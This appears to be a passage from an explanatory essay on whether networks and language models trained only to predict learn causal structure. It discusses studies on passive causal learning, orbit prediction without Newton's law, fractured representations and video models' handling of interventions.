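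A record of actions isn't always as good as an experiment, though. If doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients, and their notes don't say how sick each patient was, the drug may look harmful from the notes. The learner needs to know how the doctors chose whom to treat, or have data on whatever guided their choice.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how much a network could learn passively, only by imitating records of an expert's episodes. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, $A$ to $E$. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the results, and then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. $D$ never affected $E$ in the training graphs, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself on graphs where the strongest influence on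 $E$ came from $D$ or passed through it.

The network earned close to the maximum reward and matched the optimal choices significantly more often than four simpler strategies did, including repeating whichever action had given the highest value and relying on correlations. It couldn't have learned from the training records that $D$ affects $E$, so it must have learned how to find this out. It still needed to experiment during the test, since observation alone wasn't enough. In a harder version with ten variables, of which a cue marked five as relevant, the network experimented correctly on sets of variables that no expert had experimented on in training.

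Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It first saw four worked examples, in which only two of these properties were ever the answer. It could handle the third only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Chinchilla is far less capable than today's models, so its need for this help doesn't show whether they need it. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests whether models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra can conduct effective experiments autonomously, a more demanding task than Chinchilla's.

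These results refute the claim that passive training can't produce any causal ability, but they cover small graphs without loops. In the main experiments, the network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so it didn't have to identify the variables itself. As Lampinen and colleagues note, many deployed language models also undergo interactive training, for example on people's ratings of their answers. Training on prediction alone may therefore not explain what those models can do.

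### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that accurate prediction can coexist with the wrong underlying model. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, those positions follow from a state made up of masses, relative positions and velocities, so the researchers tested whether the network relied on that state when it learned a new task.

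The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each containing values of a simple function of the state. A network that relied on the state should give similar answers for orbits with similar states. This network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

Researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The correct law is $F \propto m_1 m_2/r^2$. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ for one and $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ for another. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true state, it found the correct law all five times.

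The gravitational force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit, so representing it does little to help a network predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force readings from every test system in the training data, since only distance changes the force within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, but it still produced a wrong law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

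In their Othello experiments, a transformer trained on game records chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but on new tasks it tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. The training still helped it judge which player had more pieces, with 96% accuracy compared with 75% for a network that learned this task from scratch. The results suggest that the network had learned much reusable information about the board, but not a complete and separate record of it.

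A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), argues that the failure with orbits comes from particular design choices and not from prediction as such. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, which makes it hard to learn that neighbouring bins are neighbouring places. The length of history that the network sees also matters. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newtonian motion approximately follows

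$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a(x_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with a long history can fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler did, without calculating $a$. If it sees only the last few positions, it has to learn the acceleration. The paper reports that transformers do learn a Newtonian model if their design favours smoothness in space, stable predictions and reliance on the recent past. None of these requirements mentions gravity. Some built-in structure was necessary here, but it was much more general than a causal graph.

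The orbit study also included a small test in which three language models from 2025 had to predict the forces from ten examples. They mostly did badly, but the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### Same picture, different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with virtually the same output. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and together the pixels form a picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among random variations. For the second, the researchers took an equivalent architecture with random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the skull.

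Because the input is a position, researchers can display the activity of every neuron as an image. The evolved network builds the skull from only 24 distinct patterns, and left-right symmetry appears early. Changing one of the network's weights can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any one weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and "entangled" because things that should vary separately affect one another.

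The researchers checked whether the trained network looked disorganized only because they had examined neurons and weights individually. They re-expressed the activity along its main directions of variation and changed many weights at once, and the contrast remained. The evidence comes from a few tiny networks, and people had selected the evolved ones over many generations. Because changing a weight intervenes on the network and not on anything it describes, the experiment bears on how easily a network could learn or invent something new, and only indirectly on whether it would predict the effects of an intervention in the world. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the connection in theory: two representations can match on every observation and differ on interventions, as the two models of rain and umbrellas did.

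Kumar and colleagues report a possible sign of the same problem in language models. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They concede that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models. The internal disorder might remain, but behavioural tests would then be a poor way to detect it, and the skull example doesn't establish how common it is in current systems.

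### Video models and unseen interventions

Researchers can test video models more directly by changing one thing in a scene and comparing the futures that a model generates. *CRONOS* (2026) points out that a model could produce a realistic video from superficial regularities, so realism alone doesn't show that it has learned causal structure.

*What-If World* (2026) tested nine leading video models on 319 pairs of driving and robotics cases, where the two cases in each pair differ in only one physical variable. Models that produced plausible individual videos often didn't respond correctly to the difference. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (October 2026) tested nine models that continue a video from a still image, and measured separately whether motion changed where it should and stayed the same where it should. All nine scored low on producing the effects of an intervention.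 In some pairs, the two videos were nearly identical even though the intervention should have had clear consequences. In others, the intervention also changed motion that it shouldn't have affected.

The *What-If World* results are good evidence that video models that make realistic predictions don't yet reliably predict the effects of interventions. They don't show that encoding causal structure would fix this, because they don't establish whether the failures come from the models' design or their training data. The cause might be training footage that shows few deliberate changes. Language models could do better on causal questions because their training text describes many interventions and their results.

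*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes a fairer comparison. Researchers would give the same amount of computation to purely predictive models and to models with explicit objects or causal structure, then test both on kinds of intervention absent from training. If the predictive models did equally well, the case for explicit structure would be overstated. The paper predicts that the predictive models will do well on familiar actions but much worse with new objects and delayed effects.

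In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) added a causal module to several existing models that predict how a scene will develop. Ordinary predictions stayed competitive, while the score for picking out the correct counterfactual outcome roughly doubled on average across eight models in a physics benchmark. In one case, the score rose from 11 to 41. The original models had evidently not learned all the causal structure that would have helped them, though more varied training data might have closed some of the gap.
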